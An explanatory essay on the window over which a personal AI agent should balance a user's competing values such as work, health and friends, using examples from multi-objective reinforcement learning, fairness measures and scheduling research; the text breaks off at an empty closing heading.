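# Over what period should an AI agent balance a user's competing values?

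## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as sending a message, booking a table or moving an appointment. A personal agent does this for one user. Most users care about several things, and many actions serve only one of them. For example, keeping an evening free to meet a deadline does nothing for a friendship. An agent that carries out a single errand hardly has to choose among the things the user cares about, because the user has already decided what the errand is for. An agent that arranges someone's time for months has to choose every day. It can serve everything the user cares about only over some period, and the length of that period determines what counts as neglect.

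Companies now offer such agents. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents a personal agent that turns a long-term goal into a plan, coordinates the person's time and resources, and keeps working after the person closes the app. One advertised use is adjusting a training plan as the rest of someone's life shifts, which already means weighing health against other things. Meta's essay on its aims, *The Future is for Everyone*, lists relationships, health, career, finances and hobbies among the things one agent will work on around the clock. The Muse announcement contains no rule for dividing the agent's effort among such goals, but Meta does promise users a complete audit trail of what the agent has done and plans to do. A user could work out from it how much effort each goal had received.

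### Twelve evenings

Suppose an assistant plans twelve evenings for a user who values work (W), health (H) and friends (F), and gives each evening to one of these values. Here are two logs of what it might do.

- Log A: WWWWHHHHFFFF
- Log B: WHFWHFWHFWHF

Each value gets four evenings in both logs, so a user who looks only at the final count cannot tell them apart. The difference shows when the logs are divided into blocks of three evenings. Every block of B contains all three values, while the blocks of A are WWW, WHH, HHF and FFF, each of which leaves out at least one value. If the plan starts on a Monday, friends get their first evening on Wednesday under B, but under A they wait eight evenings, until Tuesday of the following week. Work gets none of the last eight evenings under A, which is easier to overlook.

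The window is the period over which one adds up what each value received before judging balance. In B, any three consecutive evenings serve every value, whereas in A it takes nine.

Engineers who study wireless networks know this pair of patterns well, because devices that share a radio channel have to take turns. In *Channel Cycle Time*, Shen, Shao and colleagues (2023) compare two schedules for two users. In one, the users alternate; in the other, each user sends twice in a row. The schedules are equally fair over a window long enough for each user to send twice, but the result changes with other windows. They note that a schedule that is fair over short stretches is also fair over long ones, but the reverse may not be true, since one user may keep the channel for a while and still end up with an equal share. They consider choosing the window a hard problem in itself and propose a measure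 that doesn't need one, the average time between two turns of the same user during which everybody else has had at least one turn. If the two logs repeated without end, that time would be three evenings for B and twelve for A.

### Agent, policy, step, episode, reward vector

More exact vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. The agent takes one action per step, and in the running example each step is an evening. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick each action. "Stay with a value until it has had four evenings, then move on" produces log A. "Pick the value that has gone longest without an evening", with ties going to work and then to health, produces log B. An episode is a stretch of activity with a start and an end, after which the tallies restart. In the example, it is the twelve evenings. The window and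 the episode can differ in length. A user might want balance within every three evenings of a twelve-evening episode, or might be content with balance over several episodes.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, each step yields one number, and the agent tries to maximize the expected total. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes the version with several objectives, in which each step yields a reward vector, a list with one number per objective. Here, each objective corresponds to one of the user's values, and each number measures how much the step serves that value. If the values are listed in the order work, health, friends, an evening of work yields (1, 0, 0), an evening with friends yields (0, 0, 1), and a run with a friend would yield (0, 1, 1). The tally is the sum of these vectors. After six evenings, it is (4, 2, 0)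 in log A and (2, 2, 2) in log B.

Some researchers think one can always give each value a weight and work with a single number from the start, instead of keeping a list. Roijers and colleagues reply that people often cannot state the weights. In their example, a new train line makes a transport system more efficient but spoils a beautiful view. The planner may have no figure for the loss of beauty, yet may find it easy to choose between finished plans. However, a list does not always settle which of two results is better. For example, the tally (4, 2, 0) is higher on work than (2, 2, 2) but lower on friends. To rank them, one needs a function that turns the whole list into one score. When the purpose is to judge balance, such a function is called a balance measure.

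### Sum, minimum and product

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives three standard measures from the study of social welfare. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the tallies. Rawlsian welfare, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the smallest tally. Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the product of the tallies. Their values in the running example are as follows.

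| Evenings counted | Tally in A | Sum / minimum / product | Tally in B | Sum / minimum / product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | (3, 0, 0) | 3 / 0 / 0 | (1, 1, 1) | 3 / 1 / 1 |
| 1 to 6 | (4, 2, 0) | 6 / 0 / 0 | (2, 2, 2) | 6 / 2 / 8 |
| 1 to 9 | (4, 4, 1) | 9 / 1 / 16 | (3, 3, 3) | 9 / 3 / 27 |
| 1 to 12 | (4, 4, 4) | 12 / 4 / 64 | (4, 4, 4) | 12 / 4 / 64 |

The logs have the same sum whatever the window, because every evening adds one to it. Twelve evenings of work would also score 12. The minimum and the product differ between the logs when the window is shorter than twelve evenings, but not when it covers all twelve.

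The minimum and the product can rank plans differently. If one plan gives the three values 6, 6 and 2 hours and another gives them 4, 4 and 3, the second has the higher minimum (3 against 2) but the first has the higher product (72 against 48). The minimum depends only on the worst-served value, so gains to the others can't make up for a loss to that one. Under the product, doubling what one value gets makes up for halving what another gets, but a value that gets nothing brings the score to zero. The product also has a practical advantage when the values are measured in different units. Counting time with friends in half-hours instead of hours doubles every plan's product and leaves their order unchanged, but it can reverse a ranking by sum or by minimum.

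The sum, the product and the minimum all belong to one family, which *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (Si Salem, Iosifidis and Neglia, 2022) calls α-fairness. The α-fairness score is the sum, over all tallies *u*, of (*u*^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α), or of log *u* when α is 1. Its ranking matches that of the sum at α = 0 and that of the product at α = 1, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches that of the minimum. A higher α therefore expresses a stronger objection to inequality. The choice of α is separate from the choice of window, and the table shows that even a strong objection has no effect if the window is long enough to hide the inequality.

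### The price of a short window

The assistant could simply follow Log B if changing activities took no time, but the user has to work out where they were in a half-written document, or travel to the gym. If each change takes half an hour, the user loses one hour to the two changes in Log A and five and a half hours to the eleven in Log B. Other plans fall between these two.

| Plan | Changes of activity | Hours lost | Evenings before friends get their first |
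|---|---|---|---|
| WHF four times (log B) | 11 | 5.5 | 2 |
| WWHHFF twice | 5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| WWWWHHHHFFFF (log A) | 2 | 1 | 8 |

Each doubling of the time spent on one value doubles the wait and cuts the lost time by somewhat more than half.

The hours lost to changing activities can reverse which log scores better. If each evening has four usable hours, less half an hour on the first evening of a new activity, then over all twelve evenings A delivers 16, 15.5 and 15.5 hours to the three values and B delivers 14.5, 14 and 14. A scores higher on every measure, with a sum of 47 against 42.5, a minimum of 15.5 against 14, and a product of 3,844 against 2,842. Over the first three evenings the tallies are (12, 0, 0) for A and (4, 3.5, 3.5) for B. A still has the higher sum, but B has the higher minimum and the higher product. So even someone who has chosen the product as the measure of balance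 has to fix the window before they can say which log is better. The size of the effect depends on the half hour, which is an assumption of the example. At five minutes a change, B would lose less than an hour in all.

Wireless networks face a similar problem. *Analytical Modeling of IEEE 802.11 Type CSMA/CA Networks with Short Term Unfairness* (2016) argues that an unfair network may carry more data, because a device that holds the channel for a long stretch does not have to contend for it. But the paper considers high long-run throughput inadequate where short-term unfairness spoils the experience of users. It proposes capping the average length of one device's unbroken run and maximizing throughput within that limit. For the assistant, the equivalent would be a limit on how many evenings in a row may go to one value.

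A second drawback of a short window is that the agent has less room to wait for a good moment, which would be true even if switching had no drawbacks. The quality of a radio link varies constantly, so a base station does best if it can serve each user when that user's link is strong. Shahsavari, Shirani and colleagues (2019), in *Opportunistic Temporal Fair Mode Selection and User Scheduling for Full-duplex Systems*, study a scheduler that must give every user a set share of the time slots within a finite window. They show that its average output approaches the best long-run output as the window grows. The assistant is in much the same position if the user's friends are in town only at weekends. It can save the friends' share for those nights if the window is twelve evenings, but often can't if the window is only three.

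Si Salem and colleagues construct a case in which this second loss is half the total. A controller picks one number *x*, between 0 and some maximum, and keeps it for the whole period. In odd-numbered slots the first user receives 1 + *x* and the second 1 − *x*. In even-numbered slots both receive 1 + *x*. Over a pair of slots the second user averages exactly 1 whatever *x* is, while the first gains from a larger *x*. If the logarithmic measure (α = 1) is applied to the whole period, the best choice is therefore the maximum, which also maximises the total. If it is applied slot by slot, *x* has to stay below 1, because otherwise the second user would receive zero or less in the odd slots, and the best choice is 0.5. With a maximum of 3, the total over two slots drops from 10 to 5. They built the case to show that the loss can be large, so it is little evidence of the usual size.

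Probably no single window suits every purpose. In *Proportional Fairness in Multi-channel Multi-rate Wireless Networks-Part II*, the window depends on what the user is doing. A telephone call needs its share within a very short time, while a large download depends only on the rate over the next few seconds or even minutes. One person's values may well differ in the same way. For example, eight evenings without exercise are not obviously the same degree of neglect as eight without visiting an old friend.

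### Several people, or several values of one person

Researchers developed most of this mathematics for several people who share a resource. Alamdari and colleagues consider how to divide 80,000 vaccine doses between two countries. One plan sends 20,000 a month to the first country for two months, then the same to the second. The other sends 10,000 a month to each for four months. Each country gets 40,000 doses under both plans, but the even plan may seem fairer, particularly if early doses prevent illness. Logs A and B have the same structure. In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) describe a program closer to a personal assistant, which books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. It can't please all five with a single dinner, but it can over a series of dinners. They propose checking the tallies after every ten restaurants, which is one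 of several possible timings, and scoring them by their product.

In the formulas, one person's values can easily replace the five friends. Alamdari and colleagues note that their model for several stakeholders is functionally equivalent to the standard one for several objectives. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) already treat the entries of the reward vector as objectives of a single user, with a function describing how much overall benefit the user derives from them.

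A measure that suits dividing doses between countries may not suit dividing one user's evenings, even though the same algebra fits both. Patients in the second country gain nothing from doses that went to the first, whereas the user who works four evenings in a row also enjoys meeting friends the week after, and may have wanted that arrangement. Part of the minimum's appeal, among people, is that nobody should have to lose out for somebody else's gain. Whether one person's values are enough like several people for that reason to apply is a philosophical question. Applying these measures to one user is therefore an assumption, which researchers can test. If people who saw logs A and B side by side called them equally balanced, an agent that insisted on three-evening windows would use four and a half hours of their time on something they do not want.

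## Judging each action, each episode or the average of many episodes

People who train an agent by reinforcement learning seldom set its window as a number of evenings. They choose a balance measure and a point in the calculation at which to apply it, and that point determines the window. Below, *u* is the balance measure, r₁ to rₙ are the reward vectors of an episode with *n* steps, and E is the average over all chance outcomes, including the agent's own random choices. Researchers apply *u* at one of three points.

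| Where *u* goes | Name in the literature | Score of a policy |
|---|---|---|
| On each step's rewards | Returns of scalarised rewards | E[*u*(r₁) + … + *u*(rₙ)] |
| On each episode's totals | Expected scalarised returns | E[*u*(r₁ + … + rₙ)] |
| On the average totals of many episodes | Scalarised expected returns | *u*(E[r₁ + … + rₙ]) |

Many papers also multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, which the table leaves out.

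Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, match each formula with a situation. Judging each step suits a car that hits things, because the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of a single impact, and many light impacts do not add up to a hard one. Judging each episode suits a patient who will have a treatment once and cares about that outcome. Judging the average of many episodes suits a company that processes many videos a day and wants low power use and high speed overall.

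If *u* is a weighted sum, all three formulas give the same score, because weighting the rewards before adding and averaging them gives the same result as weighting them afterwards. With the minimum or the product, the order of operations matters. With the minimum, a policy's score can rise but never fall as you go down the table, because an episode's smallest total is at least as large as the sum of the smallest rewards of its steps, and the smallest average total is at least as large as the average of the smallest totals.

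### Splitting, alternating and tossing a coin

Suppose a user has two values and an episode has two steps. At each step, the agent can split its time between the values, which yields (1, 1), or focus on one, which yields (3, 0) or (0, 3). Focusing yields more in total, as uninterrupted time often does in practice. If *u* is the minimum of the two amounts, three policies score as follows.

| Policy | Totals in an episode | Per step | Per episode | On average totals |
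|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both steps | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Focus on one value, then the other | (3, 3) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Toss a coin once, then focus on the winner for both steps | (6, 0) or (0, 6) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Had *u* been a weighted sum with a weight of one half for each value, all three columns would read 2, 3, 3.

Judging each step separately favors splitting, even though alternating gives more of *both* values. Roijers and colleagues describe an endless version of this example, adapted from a 1982 paper by White, in which alternating gives more of both values than splitting whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. Below that, the value served second is discounted too heavily for alternating to give more of it. Judging each step can still be right if a single step that neglects a value does harm that later steps can't repair. Otherwise, it makes the agent sacrifice some of both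 values to keep each step balanced.

Alternating and the coin policy tie at 3 on average totals, but a small penalty for switching breaks the tie. If a change of focus takes half a unit from the second value, alternating yields (3, 2.5) and scores 2.5, while the coin policy never switches and still scores 3. A different policy now scores best under each formula: splitting per step, alternating per episode and the coin on average totals. Yet the coin policy leaves one value with nothing in every episode. Roijers and colleagues warn of the same problem in medicine. A policy might give one patient full relief with severe side effects, and the next patient little relief with mild side effects. The averages could look excellent, although neither patient is likely to be happy with the treatment.

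This can happen even when the agent does not act at random, because the outcomes of its actions may be uncertain. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, compare two lotteries using the sum of the squared totals as *u*, which favours lopsided results and so does not measure balance. The first lottery pays (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The second pays (1, 3) nine times out of ten and (10, 2) otherwise. If *u* is applied to the average totals, the first lottery scores higher, by 18 to 12.02. If *u* is applied to each outcome and the scores are then averaged, the second scores higher, by 19.4 to 19.

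### One user, one episode

Roijers and colleagues recommend judging a policy by its average totals when the same user runs it many times and the results accumulate, and judging each episode separately when there will be few runs or each run serves a different person. A personal agent seems to fit the first case, but only if its episodes are short compared with the time it serves. An agent that serves one user for life has, strictly speaking, one episode. If it tossed a single coin to decide which value to favor for that whole life, the user's values would be balanced only in the average over all the lives the user might have had, not in the life they actually had.

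Tossing the coin again for each short episode helps the worse-served value, but slowly. In the example without switching costs, that value gets on average nothing over one episode, 2.06 per episode over six, 2.26 over ten and 2.76 over a hundred. The coin first does better than splitting, which guarantees 2, at six episodes. A planned rotation, alternating between the values each episode, avoids just as many switches and serves both equally after two episodes, so for a single user there is little reason to leave the order to chance.

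Suppose the twelve evenings in logs A and B are divided into episodes of three evenings, and the score is again the minimum. Judging each episode separately gives log A a score of 0 four times and log B a score of 1 four times. Judging the average totals, which are (1, 1, 1) per episode for both logs, gives each log a score of 1. Episode length matters a great deal under per-episode judging because the episode is the window, but it doesn't affect the comparison under average judging, where the window is all twelve evenings however they are divided. Under per-step judging, the window is a single evening, and both logs score 0 because no evening serves more than one value.

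Hayes and colleagues give an example where the law sets the accounting period. If a power plant must keep its emissions under a yearly cap, they recommend judging average totals, because emissions may vary from day to day. If the plant pays a fine for every day above a limit, they recommend judging each episode. This treats each day as an episode. Someone who treated each year as an episode would judge the yearly cap per episode instead, and the plant would have the same obligations.

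A personal agent has no such law to go by, and a user's life rarely has an obvious point at which to restart the tallies. A designer who restarts them every Monday and judges each week by its lowest tally has decided that extra time with friends next week cannot make up for none this week. The user may want that, but the designer decided it by choosing the window, even if that choice looks like a technical setting.

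### Three workers and three toxic tasks

Mertens and colleagues argue that choosing just one of the three formulas is often a mistake, because the same actions can matter on several timescales at once. They use the example of toxicology, where a dose that is harmless once may be harmful if repeated every day. Toxicologists distinguish acute exposure (a single dose, or up to 24 hours) from sub-acute exposure (up to 28 days), sub-chronic exposure (less than 90 days) and chronic exposure.

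They imagine a company with three workers and three tasks, and an agent that decides each day who does which task. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity times (1 − the worker's skill), plus random noise, and is never below zero. Without the noise, the doses are:

| | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
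| Worker 2 (skill 0.60) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Worker 3 (skill 0.20) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

An episode lasts 30 days. Each worker gets a safety score between 0 and 1 that falls along an S-shaped curve as the dose rises. The score is 1/(1 + e^(0.5(*d* − 25))) for a day's dose *d* and 1/(1 + e^(0.02(*D* − 400))) for a month's dose *D*, so it equals one half at 25 a day and at 400 a month. In both cases *u* is the sum of the three workers' scores.

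Mertens and colleagues trained four algorithms, with three random seeds each, and compared the doses over 50 simulated months.

| What the algorithm maximised | Algorithm | What its policy did |
|---|---|---|
| Daily scores | A deep Q-network, which learns the long-run worth of each action | Seldom switched, and gave the more toxic tasks to the more skilled workers |
| The score of each month | Expected Utility Policy Gradient, which takes the doses so far into account | Rotated the workers so that all three ended near 400, at times above the daily limit |
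| The score of the average month | A version of proximal policy optimisation that applies *u* to estimated average totals | Rotated workers 1 and 2 to keep them below 400, and "sacrificed" worker 3 |
| The product of all three | An evolution strategy, which tries out random variations of a policy and moves towards those that score well | Shuffled the workers, but gave worker 3 the most toxic task even more often |

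They conclude that the problem is too hard for the company without more workers or better protection, and that an employer who looked only at single days or single months might not notice this. They suggest that the product may have let the algorithm do well on one or two timescales while neglecting another. They present the experiment as a proof of concept and call for algorithms designed for several timescales at once.

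### Timescale or sum?

A personal agent could face the same choice, with values in place of workers, so it matters why worker 3 was sacrificed. Without the noise, the formulas are simple enough to check by hand. The three schedules below are each followed for a whole month.

| Schedule | Monthly doses of workers 1, 2 and 3 | Sum of monthly scores | Lowest worker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation that equalises the doses | 406, 406, 406 | 1.40 | 0.47 |
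| Worker 1 on task 1, worker 2 on task 2, worker 3 on task 3 | 525, 300, 240 | 1.92 | 0.08 |
| Worker 3 on task 1, worker 1 on task 2, worker 2 on task 3 | 187.5, 120, 1,680 | 1.98 | 0.00 |

Sacrificing worker 3 has the highest sum. Without noise every month is the same, so it has the highest sum in each month as well as on average. An algorithm that succeeded in maximising the monthly score would therefore sacrifice worker 3 too. Expected Utility Policy Gradient instead learned a rotation worth about 1.4 by the algorithm's own measure, which suggests that training settled on a policy well short of the best. Noise would change these figures, but hardly enough to close a gap that large.

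So the sacrifice comes mainly from adding up the workers' scores rather than from the timescale. The S-shaped curve adds to the problem. It is almost flat far above 400, so further doses to a worker already there barely lower the sum, while relieving the other two raises it a good deal. If *u* were the lowest worker's score instead, the equal rotation would score 0.47 and the sacrifice 0.00, both per month and on average. A floor for each worker could also rule out the sacrifice.

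The combined result is doubtful for a similar reason. Multiplying the average daily score by the two monthly scores, again without noise, gives about 10.9 for the schedule that matches tasks to skill and about 7.9 for the one that keeps worker 3 on task 1, so the evolution strategy seems to have missed a better policy.

Mertens and colleagues' practical conclusion still holds, because no schedule keeps all three workers below 400. But the margin is less than 2%, and the monthly limit alone is enough to show this. The policy trained on daily scores is better evidence for their thesis. They count the workers under it as safe, and on a typical day the workers are. But matching tasks to skill for a month gives worker 1 a dose of 525, which an agent that judges each day separately cannot detect.

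An agent that maximizes such a sum may give up on whichever of the user's values is hardest to keep above its threshold. If a user's friendships have suffered for a long time and would take many evenings to restore, the sum may be highest when those evenings go to work and health, which need little time to stay above their thresholds. Changing the length of the window would not necessarily prevent this.

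### One algorithm for two of the formulas

Mertens and colleagues used a different algorithm for each formula, so the effect of the formula is hard to separate from that of the algorithm. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) uses one algorithm for several formulas. It writes the score of a policy as G(E[F(R)]), where R is the list of an episode's totals, F is a function applied to each episode and G is a function applied to the averages. The policy is judged on its average totals if F leaves the totals unchanged, and on each episode if G is a plain sum. The scheme doesn't cover judging each step, because F is applied only to totals. The algorithm learns from a fixed record of past episodes. It credits each action with the amount by which that action raises F, so it needs the totals so far.

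In their small example, an agent chooses between totals of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), and *u* is the sum of the logarithms, which ranks plans in the same order as the product of the two totals. If *u* is applied to each episode, (4, 4) is best, with a product of 16 against 9 for the others. If *u* is applied to the average totals over many episodes, choosing (9, 1) half the time and (1, 9) the other half is best, because the totals average (5, 5), with a product of 25. No weighted sum of the two totals selects (4, 4).

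They then tested a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers in distant parts of a grid, one passenger at a time, in episodes of 50 steps. The policy trained per episode served both groups in every episode. The policy trained on average totals served only one group in each episode, sometimes the first and sometimes the second, as in the earlier coin-toss example. When the taxi has already served the first group three times halfway through an episode, the per-episode policy switches to the second group, while the other policy continues with the first.

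A policy trained for one formula can do badly on the other. In the taxi test, the per-episode policy scored 1.20 per episode and 1.13 on average totals, on a logarithmic scale, while the policy trained on average totals scored 0.11 and 1.80. Kim and colleagues also provide a parameter, α, that moves from per-episode judging at 0 to average judging at 1. The taxi policy trained at 0.5 scored 0.19 and 1.75, close to the policy trained on average totals. In a maze with two goals, the same setting kept much more of the per-episode balance, scoring 5.9 compared with 6.7 at α = 0 and 4.1 at α = 1. Anyone who used such a parameter for a personal agent would have to look at the resulting plans, because the value of α alone is a poor guide to how the agent will behave.

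F can also favour specialising within an episode while G favours balance across episodes. In one simulation, a four-legged robot had two objectives, which were to move in two perpendicular directions. With an exponential F, which makes each further bit of progress count for more than the last, and a logarithmic G, the robot learned to keep to one direction for a whole episode, choosing one in 67% of episodes and the other in 33%. With an equally weighted sum of the objectives, it walked diagonally. Some users probably want their time arranged similarly, with whole days spent on one thing and a balance over the year. For them, G should apply to the average of the days they actually live through, because E also covers days that might have happened but didn't.

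### Soft maximin

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, propose a function that is gentler than taking the minimum but still prioritizes losses. It turns each value's number *x* into ln(*x* + 1) if *x* is positive and into 1 − e^(−*x*) otherwise, and adds up the results. A gain of 3 adds 1.39 to the score, while a loss of 3 subtracts 19.1. An agent using this function will usually attend first to a value that is doing badly, but large gains in other values still raise the score.

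One can apply the function to the rewards of each step or to the agent's long-run estimates of how much of each value it will collect if it takes a given action now. Smith and colleagues did the latter. In the two-step example, splitting and focusing both score 1.39 a step when the function is applied to each step's rewards, since 2 ln 2 equals ln 4. When it is applied to the totals, alternating scores 2.77 and splitting scores 2.20.

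The gap is wider when neglect does damage. Suppose that focusing on one value for a step takes 1 from the other, so that the step yields (3, −1) or (−1, 3). Alternating and splitting then both total (2, 2), so they tie when judged on totals. Judged step by step, alternating scores −0.66 and splitting scores 2.77, because a gain on one step can no longer cancel a loss on another. Judging on totals is right when the damage is easy to make up for, as with a missed run, but not when it is hard to make up for, as with a missed dose of insulin.

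Smith and colleagues tried the soft maximin function on a simulated agent that moves between a tile with food and a tile with drink, with an empty tile in between. Time spent on either resource drains the other. An agent that maximised the plain sum settled on one resource to avoid crossing the empty tile. Soft maximin led to a compromise between the two, as did an older function, −e^(−*x*), which gives almost no credit for gains. The two functions produced different results when Smith and colleagues added a tile with gold. Over 100 trials, the soft maximin agent spent 27.6% of its time on the empty tile, compared with 29.5% for the older function. It ended up with about three times as much food after losses, and with no significant difference in drink. When the gold was made sixteen times as valuable, the soft maximin agent spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, compared with 40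 for the older function, and gave up only a little food and drink.

Their explanation is that the older function made the agent seek balance at every moment, so it kept crossing the empty tile, which they compare to context switching. The soft maximin agent gave up some fairness at each step and got a result they call "fairer across time". This fits the half hours lost between activities in log B, but it is indirect evidence about windows because the experiment changed only the shape of the function. Both agents applied their functions at the same point in the calculation, to long-run estimates.

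## Checking balance at the end, at intervals or at every moment

Logs A and B end with the same totals, so judging an episode by its totals hides the long wait for friends in log A. A designer could shorten the episode, but then the tallies restart more often and earlier neglect drops out of the record. The other option is to keep one long episode and read the tallies at several points within it. Alamdari and colleagues give this approach a general form, which they call a fairness scheme. With a user's values in place of their stakeholders, a scheme has three parts:

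- a status function *U*, which turns the history so far into a list with one number per value, such as the evenings each has received
- a filter *B*, which picks out the moments at which to check balance
- an extended aggregation function *W*, which turns the lists from all those moments into one score

If h₁ to hₖ are the histories up to each chosen moment, the score is *W*(*U*(h₁), …, *U*(hₖ)). A policy's score is the average over the histories it may produce, so this is a form of per-episode judging.

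Alamdari and colleagues define four kinds of fairness that differ in when they are checked. Long-term fairness is checked only at the end, periodic fairness after every *p* steps, and anytime fairness after every step. Bounded fairness is checked whenever some condition holds, for example after each million doses of vaccine. The following running tallies from their two vaccine plans, in thousands of doses, show the difference.

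| Plan | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country at a time | (20, 0) | (40, 0) | (40, 20) | (40, 40) |
| Both countries every month | (10, 10) | (20, 20) | (30, 30) | (40, 40) |

Suppose *W* takes the smaller tally at each check and adds up the results.

| Check | One country at a time | Both countries every month |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term: month 4 only | 40 | 40 |
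| Periodic: months 2 and 4 | 40 | 60 |
| Anytime: every month | 60 | 100 |
| Bounded: after every 40,000 doses | 40 | 60 |

The bounded check matches the two-monthly one only because both plans ship 20,000 doses a month. If a shipment were late, the bounded check would be delayed until it was sent. A personal agent faces the same choice when the user is ill for a week. A check every seven days includes that week, but a check after every seven evenings the agent has planned leaves it out.

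Checking more often is not always better. Klassen and colleagues mention a robot that delivers goods in rounds, which would seem to ignore some people if checked halfway through a round. In the evenings example, every plan leaves two values with nothing at the end of the first evening, so an anytime check that multiplies the tallies together would score every plan zero.

### Counting from the start or from the last check

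In the vaccine example, each tally covers the whole history, not just the time since the last check. Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems*, show why this matters with an example in which one lecturer has taught 8.5 courses over four semesters, another has taught 3.5, and there are three more to assign. To score fairness, they divide the gap between the two loads by the total number of courses and subtract the result from 1.

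| Courses for the busier and the less busy lecturer | Score on this semester | Score on the whole history |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

A department that checked each semester separately would keep splitting the courses evenly, and the gap of five would never close. If it checked the whole history, it would give all three courses to the less busy lecturer. An agent faces the same choice after a month in which the user has seen no friends. A balanced week would pass a weekly check but wouldn't make up the month's shortfall.

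The whole-history score also has a weakness, which is that it divides by the total, so a gap that never changes looks smaller every semester. With even splits from now on, the score climbs to about 0.9 after ten semesters, although the busier lecturer has not been compensated. Torres and colleagues also consider multiplying older semesters by a discount factor. The score then reaches 0.99 after 2, 5 and 26 semesters for factors of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. They describe this as faster compensation, but the splits are still even, so the score rises faster only because old semesters count for less.

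They also let the planner look ahead. If the busier lecturer will be away next semester, the other will have to teach all three courses then. The best choice now is to assign 0.5 and 2.5, so that both will have taught nine by the end of next semester. Assigning 0 and 3 would overshoot, leaving them at 8.5 and 9.5. Similarly, an agent that knows the user will spend next week with friends has a reason to set aside less time for friends this week.

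### Losing track of which value went short

A simple scheme turns the list from each check into one number and then combines those numbers. Alamdari and colleagues call such schemes timepoint-first and point out that one cannot tell from a single number who was doing badly. Suppose an agent divides sixteen evenings between work (W) and health (H) and checks the balance after every four. The swinging plan is WWWH HHHH WWWW HHHH, and the one-sided plan is WWWH WWHH WWHH WWHH.

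| Evenings counted | Swinging plan (work, health) | One-sided plan (work, health) | Minimum / product in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 1 / 3 |
| 8 | (3, 5) | (5, 3) | 3 / 15 |
| 12 | (7, 5) | (7, 5) | 5 / 35 |
| 16 | (7, 9) | (9, 7) | 7 / 63 |

In the swinging plan, work is behind at some checks and health at others, while in the one-sided plan health is behind at every check. At each check, the two plans have the same minimum and the same product, so no way of combining the four numbers can distinguish them.

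Alamdari and colleagues suggest adding up each value's differences over time before combining the values into one score. Their method subtracts the average tally from each value's tally at every check, then totals these differences separately for each value. The score is minus the sum of the squares of these totals. In the swinging plan, the differences cancel and the score is 0. In the one-sided plan, they total +4 for work and −4 for health, so the score is −32.

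I would be wary of the 0, though, because the swinging plan includes five evenings in a row without work, while the one-sided plan never neglects either value for more than three.

 The measure detects lasting disadvantage and forgives long gaps, so a designer who objects to both needs a separate limit on gaps.

### Short blocks and long runs

The rule that a schedule fair over short stretches is also fair over long ones holds for a user's values too, provided that balance means giving each value a fixed share. Suppose value *i* is due a share *s*ᵢ of all service. In block *b*, which has *p* steps, let *x*ᵢ(*b*) be the service to value *i* and *X*(*b*) the service to all values together. The block meets the shares if, for every value,

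*x*ᵢ(*b*) ≥ *s*ᵢ · *X*(*b*).

Adding up these inequalities for *m* consecutive blocks gives

*x*ᵢ(1) + … + *x*ᵢ(*m*) ≥ *s*ᵢ · (*X*(1) + … + *X*(*m*)),

which is the same condition for the whole run. So if every block meets the shares, every run of whole blocks does too. The converse is false, as the three-evening blocks of log A show. The runs must also consist of whole blocks. The first four evenings of log B are WHFW, which give health only a quarter.

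*Temporal Fair Division* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2024) studies people who divide a new set of indivisible goods every day. A common standard is that nobody should envy another person's bundle once one item is removed from it. If one item arrives each day and always goes to the same person, each day's division meets this standard, but the combined division soon does not. Similarly, an agent that lets a user's time with friends fall one evening short each week could leave it 52 evenings short over a year.

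Cookson and colleagues therefore treat daily and overall fairness as separate demands and ask which can be met together if the planner knows all future goods. With two people, some allocation always meets the one-item standard both on each day and for the running total up to each day. With more people, meeting the standard for every running total is sometimes impossible, even without the daily demand.

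Comparing rates can also break the link between blocks and runs. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, consider programs that accept or reject applicants from two groups and should accept similar fractions of both. Their counterexample carries over to an agent that answers invitations:

| | Invitations from friends | Requests from work | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 | 9 | None |
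| Week 2 | 9 | 1 | All |

The two acceptance rates are equal in each week, but over both weeks the agent accepts 90% of the invitations from friends and 10% of the requests from work. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that a program can always equalize the rates by rejecting everybody, but a user who asks for balance is unlikely to mean that.

Cano and colleagues show that limits on each group's own rate do carry over from short periods to longer ones. If the agent accepts between 40% and 60% of the invitations from friends every week, it also does so over any number of weeks, as adding up the weekly counts shows. This suggests giving each value its own minimum instead of only comparing it with the others.

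In their tests, however, the limits often failed. They ran a "shield", a program that overrides another program's decisions when necessary, over ten periods of 50 decisions each. Repeating the same one-period shield kept the two groups' acceptance rates close enough in 95.7% of runs. A shield with separate limits for each group did so in 83.1%, because it does nothing in a period with too few applicants from either group. Recomputing the shield at the start of each period, taking earlier decisions into account, did so in 100%.

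### Fixed blocks and sliding windows

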